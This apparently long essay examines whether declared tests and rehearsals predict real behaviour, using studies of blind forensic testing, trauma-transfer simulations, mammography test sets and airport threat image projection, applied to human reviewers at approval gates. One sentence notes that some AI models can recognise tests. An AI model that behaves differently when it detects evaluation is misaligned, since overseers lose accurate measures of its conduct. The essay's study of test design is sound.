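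The experiment also tested whether answers to written dilemmas predicted which students would press the button. All the students had rated ten dilemmas, and each received a score for how far they favoured causing a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Among students who imagined the mice, the odds of pressing the button were 2.14 times as high for each extra point on the five-point scale. Among those who faced real mice, the odds were 1.35 times as high, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical answers have little value for predicting behaviour.

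That conclusion about individuals is less well supported than the finding about the average. The published statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the 1.35 figure, so the real relationship could have been as strong as the imagined one. The real and imagined figures differ by less than one standard error. Bostyn and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 5.6 in favour of no relationship. That is moderate support, but the number depends on how large an effect one thought likely beforehand.

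Timing may also explain part of the difference. The students who imagined the mice did so right after rating the ten dilemmas, while the others rated the dilemmas one or two weeks before coming to the laboratory. People tend to answer more consistently within a single questionnaire than across two weeks.

The two groups also differed in more than the stakes. The students in the room had a running timer and an experimenter behind them. They were also unsure whether the danger was real. On average they put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, although only 12 were completely certain. The results stayed much the same when Bostyn and colleagues left out the sceptics or adjusted for how sceptical each student was. Still, the experiment compared an imagined danger with one the students doubted, whereas a reviewer at a live system normally knows the danger is real.

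Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the study was not the first such comparison, since they had published several themselves, and noted that it had changed both the victims and the type of harm. Bialek (2019) disputed the broader view that trolley dilemmas teach little about real moral decisions. In their reply, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) cited three findings behind their conclusion that people react differently to real dilemmas. The first, the greater willingness to press the button, does not depend on the doubtful correlation.

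The experiment gives reason for caution about asking reviewers what they would do at a gate. People's answers can overstate by a factor of two how often they will do nothing, even when the question describes the situation accurately and involves no skill. An exercise in which reviewers actually approve or refuse requests at least avoids asking them to predict their own behavior, though it still leaves out the harm. The experiment does not show that real stakes make reviewers more willing to stop things, because pressing the button reduced the total harm but made the student responsible for hurting a particular mouse, whereas refusing a request at a gate rarely hurts anyone so directly.

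### Samples disguised as patients'

Drug-testing laboratories provide evidence on the effect of knowing about a test, because an inspector can send a urine sample openly as a test or disguise it as a patient's. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study that sent samples both ways. When the samples were disguised, the laboratories more often missed drugs that were present and reported drugs that were not.

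The laboratories missed fewer drugs and raised fewer false alarms on declared samples, so they were better at telling which samples contained drugs, apparently because they took more care. If knowing about the test had only made staff more suspicious, they would have missed fewer drugs but raised more false alarms. A declared rehearsal of an approval gate could likewise overstate how well reviewers can tell requests apart, and adjusting for their threshold would not correct the overstatement.

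Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported very large error rates in their blind study for the US Centers for Disease Control (*JAMA*, 1985). They sent prepared samples to 13 laboratories through the methadone clinics those laboratories served. The ranges below run from the best laboratory to the worst.

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
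| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

The laboratories did much better on samples that they knew to be tests. A range between extremes does not describe the typical laboratory, but it does show how far a declared result could overstate a laboratory's accuracy on ordinary samples. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the 350 or so laboratories in one voluntary programme were usually 90% to 95% accurate on declared tests. A clinic that relied on such a figure could have been using a laboratory that missed every sample containing cocaine.

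A later pilot study found a difference in the same direction. In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent declared and blind samples to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. The blind samples produced more "apparent false-negatives", but Davis and colleagues had significant difficulty running the blind tests and comparing them with the declared ones.

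The gap between blind and declared results does not measure only the effect of knowing about the test, because a blind sample also tests the steps before analysis. It goes through the customer's paperwork and the laboratory's reception desk before anyone analyses it, and a mistake at any stage can look like a missed drug. A declared sample skips most of the stages before analysis. Blind testing is therefore better for judging a whole procedure.

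### How Houston keeps a test blind

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, began planting blind cases in its ordinary casework in 2015. By 2018, it aimed for blind cases to equal about 5% of monthly casework. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares them. According to Hundl and colleagues, the division's staff first studied real submissions, including their packaging and the wording of requests.

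For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the supplier's label. They invent a suspect with a name from an online generator, a made-up driver's licence number and an address from a map of Houston. They get a real case number from the police records system. The blood then goes into the same kit that officers use and passes through the police property room.

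Fingerprints are harder to fake, because examiners search them against databases. Houston had staff volunteers' prints entered in the local database under false names. The quality division uses these prints only for property and non-violent crimes, because for more serious crimes the laboratory searches state and federal databases, where the volunteers appear under their real names.

Some kinds of case also need a police officer to request the analysis, so several officers let the quality division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time, so that a puzzled reply to an analyst's question doesn't reveal the test. An organisation planting requests at an approval gate would need similar help from the colleague named as the requester.

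Analysts still recognized some of the tests. The handwriting on early forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One examiner found fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody using it would touch, and another correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before. The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for identifying a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess, and it uses their reasons to make the tests harder to recognize.

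By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 planted cases. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were in a special check. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%. The rate was 11% for seized drugs and 3% for blood tests. These are minimum figures, because someone may suspect a test without reporting it, even with a gift card offered for doing so.

The rewards also made analysts more alert to the programme. If staff treat every case as a possible test, they treat real cases that way too, so the blind results still describe their real work while the programme continues. The results would stop being a good guide if the laboratory ended the programme and staff relaxed. With an occasional blind exercise, a rumour could change reviewers' behaviour for just that week, so the results might not describe their usual work.

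Anyone who relies on blind tests faces the problem of disguising them, including airport inspectors who carry fake weapons through checkpoints and developers of AI models that can recognise tests.

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. The standard for blood alcohol was strict, since the reported concentration had to match the known one within the margin of measurement. Analysts had no failures in the 368 blood cases they did not recognise as tests, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.8%. Other standards were looser. For example, a fingerprint case could pass without producing a print if the analyst used the right sequence of techniques.

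The programme also exposed faults. In one drug case, a box was ticked on the form to request fingerprint work on the packaging. A supervisor and then an analyst were supposed to check for the tick, but both missed it. The drug analysis went ahead and ruined the chance of fingerprinting the packaging. The laboratory then added a third check. A declared test using only a labelled powder would not have revealed this fault, because there would have been no police form to misread.

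The disguise could also hide the testers' own errors. An analyst once correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Anyone who rehearses an approval gate needs a way to discover that a decision marked wrong was correct.

### When examiners expect a match

Knowing about a test does not always improve performance. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) discusses a 2023 test run by a commercial provider, Collaborative Testing Services, in which examiners knew they were being tested. They had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet. None did, and one was an easy case because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, 19% of the answers wrongly declared a match.

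On earlier tests from the same provider, error rates were generally 1% or less. Several things may have made this one different, including clearer marks on the bullets in some test kits than in others. But some examiners also assumed that a test had to contain a match, so they needed to see less similarity before declaring one. Reviewers in a declared rehearsal may similarly look for the one planted request they expect and relax once they find it, or they may stop a harmless request because they haven't found the planted one yet.

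In Houston's blind firearms tests, by contrast, examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021, including 143 comparisons of items from different guns and 386 of items from the same gun. At the error rate of the 2023 test, the examiners would have made about 27 false matches.

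However, they gave no definite answer in 225 of those 529 comparisons, or 43%. (Neuman and colleagues give 40.3%, because they include 29 items unfit for comparison in the total.) The examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the pairs from different guns. Neuman and colleagues do not treat these answers as errors, since damaged bullets may not carry enough information. Scurich and Albright argue that a test must score every answer, including inconclusive ones.

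Escalation raises the same issue. A reviewer who escalates every difficult request will never approve a dangerous one, but someone else then has to decide. A gate's catch rate usually counts escalations as catches, so it is reliable only if the person who receives them decides well.

Houston's figures cannot predict the share of inconclusive answers in real casework either, because the laboratory deliberately makes its blind firearms cases hard. About half of the comparisons involved two guns of the same class, which leave similar marks. The cases are therefore not typical, even though the examiners don't know they are being tested. Like Apollo's attacks on Anthropic's classifier, they help find the limits of performance but can't predict how often a given result will occur in ordinary use.

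The zero error rate was also the result of examiners working in pairs. A second examiner checked every comparison in the blind cases and could normally see the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner could not see it. Houston's records fit that pattern. When the laboratory hid the first conclusion in 40 special checks, eight led to a consultation because the examiners disagreed. In the ordinary blind cases, it recorded only one disagreement over a comparison after it began documenting disagreements in 2018. The cases differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is directly relevant to gates like Citibank's, where an approver knows that a checker has already agreed. A rehearsal in which both reviewers decide independently would exaggerate the protection a second signature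 gives at work.

### From laboratories to approval gates

A blind test also changes what the subject believes is at stake. A Houston analyst who mistakes a planted blood sample for a real one believes a driver's conviction may depend on the result. When the sample is declared as a test, the analyst knows no driver is involved but may worry about failing. The difference between declared and blind results therefore combines the effect of knowing it is a test with the effect of believing that someone could be harmed.

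An organisation could separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of expecting a test by telling some reviewers that a few of the coming week's requests will be planted, without saying which, and telling other reviewers nothing. Both groups would face real stakes on most requests, but only the informed group would expect a test. The organisation could then estimate the effect of the stakes by comparing the informed group with a third group who knew that every request was harmless, provided that planted requests were equally common in these two groups.

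The stakes in these experiments were also unlike those at most approval gates. Enke's students could win money for themselves, whereas a reviewer's mistake usually harms someone else, such as a patient or the users of a production system. The experiment with mice comes closer to that, but each student in it made one decision with full attention, and a reviewer may make a hundred in a day.

Laboratory reports and approvals also differ in which decision takes effort. An analyst has to do some work to report that a sample contains nothing, while a reviewer can approve a request with one click. Refusing takes effort and holds up a colleague. None of these experiments put that kind of pressure on one side of the decision, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how far such pressure will raise its reviewers' threshold for refusing.

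## Doctors' decisions in simulation and at work

Emergency physicians in smaller hospitals often have to decide whether to transfer an injured patient to a trauma centre. They can admit the patient or send the patient home on their own authority, but a transfer takes more effort because it requires an ambulance and the cooperation of a second hospital. Trauma centres reduce deaths among the severely injured, and American guidelines call for transferring these patients. Yet 30% to 70% of severely injured patients who first arrive at other hospitals stay there.

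Transferring a patient is a form of escalation, so a simulation of the decision to transfer is much like a rehearsal of an approval gate. In *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) built such a simulation and compared its results with hospital records of the same physicians' decisions.

### A shift compressed into 45 minutes

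The simulation ran on a website. Each physician received a random selection of 36 cases: 13 patients with severe injuries, 13 with minor ones and 10 with no injury, who served as distractors. For each patient, the physician saw a drawing, a history, examination findings and vital signs that changed every ten seconds. Physicians could order tests, consult specialists and choose from 25 treatments. Severely injured patients who did not get the right treatment deteriorated and died. Physicians were instructed to decide as they would on a regular shift.

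Of 180 physicians invited, 45 took part, and 38 worked at hospitals whose records were available. They completed an average of 20 of their 26 injury cases, at about 2.6 minutes each. For the comparison, Mohan and colleagues took records from January 2021 to October 2024 and used an algorithm to convert diagnosis codes into injury severity scores, counting scores of 16 or more as severe.

| | Simulation | Practice |
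|---|---|---|
| Severe cases, as a share of all injuries | 50% | about 1.5% |
| Severe cases transferred (catch rate) | 84% | about 22% (2 of 9 a year) |
| Minor cases transferred (false-alarm rate) | 37% | about 2.6% (15 of 579 a year) |
| Median sensitivity | 1.9 | 2.44 |
| Median threshold | 0.47 | 3.38 |

The percentages for actual practice are approximate because they come from two medians, nine severely injured patients seen per physician per year and two transferred. But the gap between simulation and practice is far too large for this to matter. A hospital that used the simulated catch rate as a forecast would have expected seven or eight transfers out of nine.

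Mohan and colleagues calculated sensitivity and threshold with logarithms of odds:

sensitivity = ln(catch rate ÷ miss rate) − ln(false-alarm rate ÷ correct-pass rate)

threshold = −ln(false-alarm rate ÷ correct-pass rate)

For the simulation, the overall rates give a sensitivity of ln(0.84 ÷ 0.16) − ln(0.37 ÷ 0.63), or about 2.2, and a threshold of 0.5. For practice, the medians give ln(2 ÷ 7) − ln(15 ÷ 564), or about 2.4, and a threshold of 3.6. These differ a little from the figures in the table, which are medians of the physicians' individual scores. On the different scale used for permission prompts, d′, which assumes bell curves, sensitivity was about 1.3 in the simulation and 1.2 in practice.

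By either measure, physicians told severe injuries from minor ones about equally well in both settings, and almost all of the fall in the catch rate came from a higher threshold for transfer. If a physician kept the simulated sensitivity of 2.2 but transferred only 2.6% of minor cases, the catch rate would fall from 84% to about 19%, or to about 27% if calculated with bell curves. The rate in the records was about 22%, between these two estimates.

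This suggests a better way to forecast from a rehearsal. An organisation seldom knows how many dangerous requests its reviewers miss at work, but it can often find out how many harmless ones they stop. It could calculate the catch rate from the sensitivity measured in rehearsal and the false-alarm rate in ordinary work. This method would have given roughly the right answer here, but one success with group medians is weak evidence. The method also assumes that the planted cases are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

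### Why physicians transferred so few patients at work

The rarity of severe injuries at work could explain the whole change. In the simulation, half of the injured patients needed a transfer. If the median physician had made the same kinds of decisions at work, they would have transferred about 214 people with minor injuries a year along with seven or eight with severe ones, which is more minor cases than trauma centres would want.

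Signal detection theory also allows a rough estimate of how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error, given how common severe cases are. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the simulated decisions fit someone who considers a missed severe injury about one and a half times as bad as a needless transfer, compared with about 13 times as bad for the decisions at work. So physicians may have cared more about misses when the patients were real and still transferred far fewer people, because nearly everyone they saw had a minor injury. But the figures would look the same if physicians had adjusted too little for how much rarer severe injuries were at work, as people often do.

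The effort of arranging a transfer probably matters too. Mohan and colleagues deliberately left much of the ordinary effort of clinical work out of the simulation, so that physicians would complete enough cases for statistical analysis. For example, they offered 25 tests and treatments, down from 250 in an earlier version. They suspect that this simplification is one reason thresholds in the simulation did not match those at work. Two further versions could help separate the explanations, one with very few severe cases and another in which every transfer required a phone call.

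Differences between the patients may explain some of the change. The patients with minor injuries whom physicians saw at work must have included many with sprains and cuts that no physician would consider a reason for transfer, which would lower the false-alarm rate without any change in threshold. That can't explain why the physicians also didn't transfer most of their severely injured patients. But the severity scores for real patients came from diagnosis codes, which may include injuries the physician didn't know about when deciding. If severe cases were harder to recognise at work than in the simulation, and minor ones easier, the results could look much like a higher threshold.

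Almost all of the 12 physicians whom Mohan and colleagues interviewed said the simulation resembled their work. One praised it for "recreating the chaos" of an emergency department, though another called it "too artificial". Evidently, an exercise can feel like the job and require similar thinking, yet people in it can say yes and no at quite different rates than they do at work.

### Ranking the physicians

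In the group as a whole, physicians with higher sensitivity in the simulation did not tend to have higher sensitivity at work. Among those who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the two sensitivities were moderately correlated (0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76). Among those who saw fewer, the correlation was −0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to 0.50).

Mohan and colleagues had planned this split in advance, which makes the result for busier physicians more credible. Noise in the records may explain the difference. A physician who sees five severely injured patients a year would have seen about 19 in the period studied, and with so few patients, chance could easily move a catch rate of 22% by ten percentage points. Alternatively, the simulation may not capture how less experienced physicians decide.

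Physicians' thresholds in the simulation and at work had a correlation of only 0.22 (interval −0.12 to 0.51), which was not statistically significant. Noise in the records is a poor explanation for the weak correlation, because the threshold formula uses only the false-alarm rate, and the median physician had treated more than 2,000 people with minor injuries. Noise in the simulation is also a poor explanation, because physicians decided similar cases consistently. Their reliability for minor injuries was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which would reduce a true correlation by only about a tenth.

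The small sample is a more serious problem. Mohan and colleagues wanted 64 physicians but could compare only 38, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.5. But nothing in the data suggests that physicians who readily transfer simulated patients also readily transfer real ones. Physicians' consistency within the simulation may reflect how they chose to play it that day. Similarly, in Groeger and Murphy's study, drivers' performance on one simulator was related to their performance on the other but had little relation to their performance on the road.

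An organisation could therefore make a serious mistake by using a rehearsal to identify its most cautious reviewers, because those who stop the most requests in the exercise may be no more likely than their colleagues to stop one at work.

### Trainees who scored higher with real patients

Scores in other medical simulations have correlated more strongly with scores at work, and in some of them people scored higher at work than in the exercise. In *Simulation versus real-world performance*, Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019) followed trainee emergency physicians (residents) at Queen's University in Canada. Senior physicians used the same form in simulated examinations and in the emergency department to score how far each resident could be trusted to manage a critically ill patient. For the 17 residents scored in both settings, the correlation was 0.63.

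With 17 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The group also ranged from first-year to fifth-year residents. If senior residents did better both in simulation and at work, that alone would produce a correlation, even if the simulation could not show which of two residents in the same year was better. An organisation choosing among reviewers with similar experience needs a simulation that can make that distinction.

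The average score was 4.19 at work and 3.34 in simulation. The true gap may have been smaller, since Weersink and colleagues also report averages of 3.33 for the summer examinations and 3.98 for the winter ones. The higher scores at work do not show that residents treated real patients better. A resident and a supervisor could decide together after a case whether to fill in the form, so good performances may have been more likely to be scored. The supervisors knew the residents and often completed the form some time later. They also had a real patient to look after, and their comments dealt with leadership and general management, whereas examiners in the simulation noted details such as starting to pace the heart late or giving too little painkiller.

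The cases also differed, because every simulated examination used set emergencies, while residents in the department saw whatever came in, from seizures to strokes. This study compared two sets of opinions, whereas the trauma study took its clinical practice results from the physicians' decisions.

A trial of physiotherapists controlled the scoring more tightly. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* (Moss, Barnett-Harris and colleagues, 2022) studied physiotherapists who had trained overseas and wanted to register in Australia. Each took examinations with real patients and with actors, in random order. Two assessors attended every examination and used the same criteria.

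| | Candidates | Passed with real patients | Passed with actors | Same result in both | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 25 | 50% | 42.7% | 73.4% | 0.51 |
| Main trial | 144 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 58.3% | 0.28 |

The main trial only weakly supports Moss and colleagues' conclusion that simulation can identify who is competent to practise. With those pass rates, two unrelated examinations would give the same result for about 49% of candidates, so the 58.3% agreement is a small improvement on chance. Some of the disagreement would exist between any two examinations, though, because an examination of one patient is a small sample of a physiotherapist's work.

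The assessment rules are more likely than the candidates' own stakes to explain the higher pass rate with real patients. In hospital, an assessor who saw a possible danger to the patient could stop the clock, prompt the candidate and let the examination continue. Assessors had no duty of care to an actor, and simulated examinations had no such pause. Hospitals also supplied whichever patient was available, while specialists wrote the simulated cases to test the required standard. The candidates' stakes probably don't explain the gap, because it grew from about 7 percentage points in the pilot, where only examinations with real patients counted towards registration, to 11 in the main trial, where either kind could count.

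Reviewers at approval gates get similar help at work when they can ask a colleague or look up an earlier decision. If they have to decide alone in a rehearsal, the results may measure their own skill well but underestimate how well the gate performs.

### Mammograms in test sets and in the clinic

There is more evidence from breast-cancer screening. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for further tests. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so it can take years to learn from ordinary work how many cancers a radiologist misses. Several countries therefore use test sets, collections of old mammograms with known outcomes and a high share of cancers.

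*Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 2000) includes an early comparison of radiologists' performance on a test and in the clinic, which Rutter published with the physician Stephen Taplin. The 27 radiologists worked at a health plan in Washington State. About 27% of the 113 mammograms in the test set came from women with cancer, compared with 0.8% in the clinic. Overall, the radiologists tended to catch cancers more often and raise false alarms less often in the clinic than on the test.

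A study of 83 American radiologists found a similar difference. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) reports an average catch rate of 69% on the test sets and 87% in the clinic, with false-alarm rates of 26% and 9%. This is the reverse of the trauma result. The radiologists' threshold hardly moved, in that misses and false alarms stayed roughly in balance, but their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer (d′) rose from about 1.1 on the test to 2.5 in the clinic.

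The test sets contained harder images than clinical practice did. Miglioretti and colleagues also scored the two settings differently, comparing test answers with an expert panel's opinion and clinical decisions with whether the woman developed cancer. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that radiologists read images twice as well when a woman's health depends on it.

Another comparison largely removes both problems. The researchers looked up how radiologists had originally judged the test images in the clinic, and scored both readings by whether the woman had cancer. Catch rates were now similar, at 72–83% on the tests and 73–83% in the clinic. False-alarm rates were lower on the tests (31–38%) than in the clinic (38–53%), although the difference was clearly significant for only two of the five sets. Different people had done most of the original readings, so this doesn't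 show how individuals changed between settings. But it suggests that most of the gap between 69% and 87% came from the choice of images and the scoring, and little from the test atmosphere.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, came closer to isolating the effect of the setting by asking nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. They may have been less careful in the laboratory because their readings had no consequences for patients. However, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) report in *Screening Mammography* that computer-aided diagnosis was available only for the clinical readings. Radiologists in Rutter and Taplin's study likewise had images in the clinic that the test did not provide.

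Soh and colleagues tried to give mammogram readers the same information in a test as they had in clinical work. Ten expert readers in New South Wales, nine of them radiologists, each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. Performance was, if anything, better on the test. Overall scores were significantly higher on the test in four of the 15 comparisons between a reader's test and clinical results, and significantly lower in none. The median share of cancers caught was also higher on the test, but not significantly.

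The selection of images could have produced this improvement by itself. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that reader had caught in the clinic and ten that reader had missed. Choosing images this way sets the clinical catch rate at 50%, well below what these experts would normally achieve. Some of the misses must have been momentary lapses, and a reader who looks again will catch some of those cancers in any setting. The reader will also miss a few of the cancers caught the first time, but for an expert these new misses should be fewer than the new catches. Five other experts read one of these sets twice under identical test conditions, and their median catch rate was 70% both times.

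An organisation has the same problem if it builds a rehearsal from requests its reviewers once wrongly approved. The reviewers will do better on those requests than they did originally, because they got every one wrong the first time. They will probably also do worse than they do on dangerous requests in general, because the requests reviewers miss tend to be the hard ones.

Where readers took the test made little difference. Soh and colleagues measured how closely each reader's test ratings agreed with their ratings in the clinic. On the scale they used, 1 is perfect agreement and two unrelated readings would score about 0.5. Agreement was 0.72 when readers took the test at their usual workplace and 0.73 when they took it in a laboratory. It was 0.69 for the group who did not get the women's earlier mammograms for comparison. Two readings under identical conditions scored 0.77, so the tests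 with earlier images came fairly close to the best result one could expect.

*Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) also found no overall difference in how well radiologists read test sets at work and at conference workshops. However, the radiologists were not randomly assigned, and those who read for the national screening programme did better at workshops. Still, these results are a reason for designers of approval-gate rehearsals to spend less effort on recreating the office and more on giving reviewers the logs, earlier requests and other information they would normally have.

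Rehearsals can also overestimate performance. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists missed 12% of cancers on a test set where half the cases were cancers, but 30% of the same cancers when researchers slipped them into clinical work at a rate of about one in a hundred. When the images are the same, the rarity of cancer in clinical work can reduce detection more than any extra care for real patients improves it.

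### Ranking the radiologists

Mammography studies give only modest support for using test sets to rank doctors. Rutter and Taplin separated accuracy from the tendency to call a mammogram positive, much as signal detection theory does. The correlation between test and clinic was −0.03 for accuracy and 0.21 for the tendency to call mammograms positive, and both intervals included zero. Across all their test sets, Miglioretti and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 for catch rates and 0.14 for false-alarm rates, neither of which was significant.

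Even a perfect test would correlate imperfectly with radiologists' recorded catch rates, because chance affects those rates. In the first round of Miglioretti and colleagues' study, the radiologists whose catch rates could be estimated had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer in three years. If a radiologist truly catches 87% of cancers, chance would typically shift the rate recorded over that many cases by six or seven percentage points.

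Clinical false-alarm rates were precise, because the same study had more than 3,500 cancer-free mammograms for the average radiologist, but the test still hardly predicted them. Similarly, trauma physicians' readiness to transfer people with minor injuries was well measured at work but had little relation to the simulation. However, Rutter and Taplin's data show a correlation of 0.41 for false-alarm rate alone, and a British study of 39 readers found a moderate correlation for a similar measure.

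Miglioretti and colleagues found a stronger relationship for some test sets. In sets where 15 of about 110 mammograms showed cancer and more of the cancers were subtle, the correlation for catch rates was 0.46 (interval 0.16 to 0.69). In sets with 30 cancers, it was −0.28, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Subtle cancers probably help because a cancer that everybody catches cannot separate a good radiologist from a poor one. The benefit of having fewer cancers is harder to explain, though having fewer brings the test a little closer to ordinary work. The finding comes from one of several ways of dividing the data and rests on 36 sets of results. It would be worth testing at an approval gate, because designers there often plant many obviously dangerous requests, and stopping them all may show only that a reviewer was reading them.

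## Fake weapons in airport baggage

Evans and colleagues slipped known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work for a single study, and many airports do much the same with fake weapons every day. The reviewers at this approval gate are screeners, the security officers who watch the X-ray screen. They either clear a bag or reject it, and rejection is a form of escalation because it normally leads to a further search. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so airports learn very little from real threats about how well screeners would spot a bomb.

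### How threat image projection works

Airports call the technique threat image projection. Software occasionally takes an X-ray picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and merges it into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, at a random position. The screener sees what looks like a bag with a weapon inside and must decide whether to press a button.

Pressing the button brings up a message that says whether the weapon was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the bag still belongs to a real passenger. Otherwise, the bag goes for a search. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss. The system records every catch and miss. European Union rules require extra training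 for screeners whose catch rate falls below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

This rehearsal takes place during real work, with screeners at their usual machines and the usual queue of passengers. Screeners know that the software tests them but not which bags it uses, so they can't save their effort for the test. The stakes are less realistic than they seem, though, because real bombs are so much rarer than projected ones that a screener who sees a bomb on the screen can be almost certain it is fake. The screener still has to press the button, but may be thinking more about the score than about the safety of the aircraft.

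The software also can't measure false alarms, because it adds weapons to real bags but never plants a bag known to be harmless. Some airports use a second version that shows a complete image of a prepared bag, with or without a weapon. This works only where screeners can't see the luggage itself, as with suitcases bound for the hold. At most approval gates for payments or software commands, the reviewer also sees only what is on the screen, so an organisation could plant whole requests, including harmless ones, and measure both missed threats and false alarms.

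### How many fake weapons it takes to rank a screener

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public analysis of such scores. It uses four years of records from the cabin-baggage checkpoints of one European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1,199,838 projected images. The software put a fake item into 2.9% of bags.

They first checked how consistent the scores were. They randomly split each screener's responses into two halves, calculated a catch rate for each half and correlated the two across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the screeners' positions relative to one another were exactly the same in both halves, and 0 would mean that the differences between screeners were due entirely to chance.

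Reliability rises with the number of images, because lucky and unlucky draws even out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how fast. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The formula matched the airport's data closely. When the average catch rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, doubling the number of images raises reliability to about 0.82 (1.4 ÷ 1.7), and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390 images. The formula also works for shorter tests.

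| Planted cases per reviewer | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.82 |
| 386 | 0.90 |

If a bank plants one fake request with each reviewer every six months, only about 4% of the variation between reviewers' scores after a year reflects real differences between them. Raising that share to 70% would take fifty years. With 20 fake requests per reviewer in each half-yearly exercise, it would take two and a half years, by which time some reviewers will have left and others will have changed.

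These figures depend on how much reviewers differ. If the average screener catches 85% of images, a reliability of 0.7 from 100 images implies that screeners' true catch rates have a standard deviation of only about five percentage points. If reviewers at another gate differed by twice as much, about 25 planted cases would give the same reliability. Reviewers of permission prompts could well differ that much, since some seem to read everything and others nothing.

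A common rule is that a reliability of 0.7 is enough to divide people roughly into groups, while a score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. Few airports could meet the higher standard. The average screener in the study saw 345 projected images in half a year. In the first half-year, 52% of screeners saw too few images for a reliability of 0.9, and in the last half-year all of them saw too few.

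Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images at the start and 189 at the end because screeners' scores improved. As more screeners came close to a perfect score, the differences between them shrank, and noise made up a larger share of the variation in scores. Hofer and Schwaninger had the same problem in 2005 with cabin baggage, where screeners caught nearly everything and the scores were unreliable.

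Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images in the library. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but each object appeared in four images taken from different angles. At 345 images per half-year, a screener who worked there throughout could have seen many of the objects several times. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which practice made people much better at identifying weapons in X-ray images, but part of the gain applied only to the images they had practised on.

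With this many planted cases, an airport can also see whether screeners tire. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) cites an earlier analysis by Meuter and Lacherez, in which the catch rate fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to half an hour, and only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser found a similar pattern in sessions of up to an hour. This decline is far smaller than the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%. One reason may be that screeners are professionals whose whole task is to look for weapons. The projected images may also help to keep them alert.

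### From projected weapons to real ones

A screener who consistently spots projections could still be poor at spotting real weapons. To check this, Buser and colleagues used the airport's covert tests, in which auditors pose as passengers and try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. They kept only tests in which the item was in the baggage and had to show up on the X-ray.

The paper gives the number of tests as both 1,184 and 1,194. The analysis used 1,184 tests of 468 screeners, which fits the reported average of 2.53 tests per screener. The 1,194 figure comes from the earlier version in Buser's thesis, which had 474 screeners.

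Screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, and those with higher projection scores found it more often. The odds of finding it were 1.46 times as high for each additional standard deviation in score, with a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 1.72. If a screener with an average score finds 79% of items, one scoring a standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one scoring a standard deviation lower would find about 72%.

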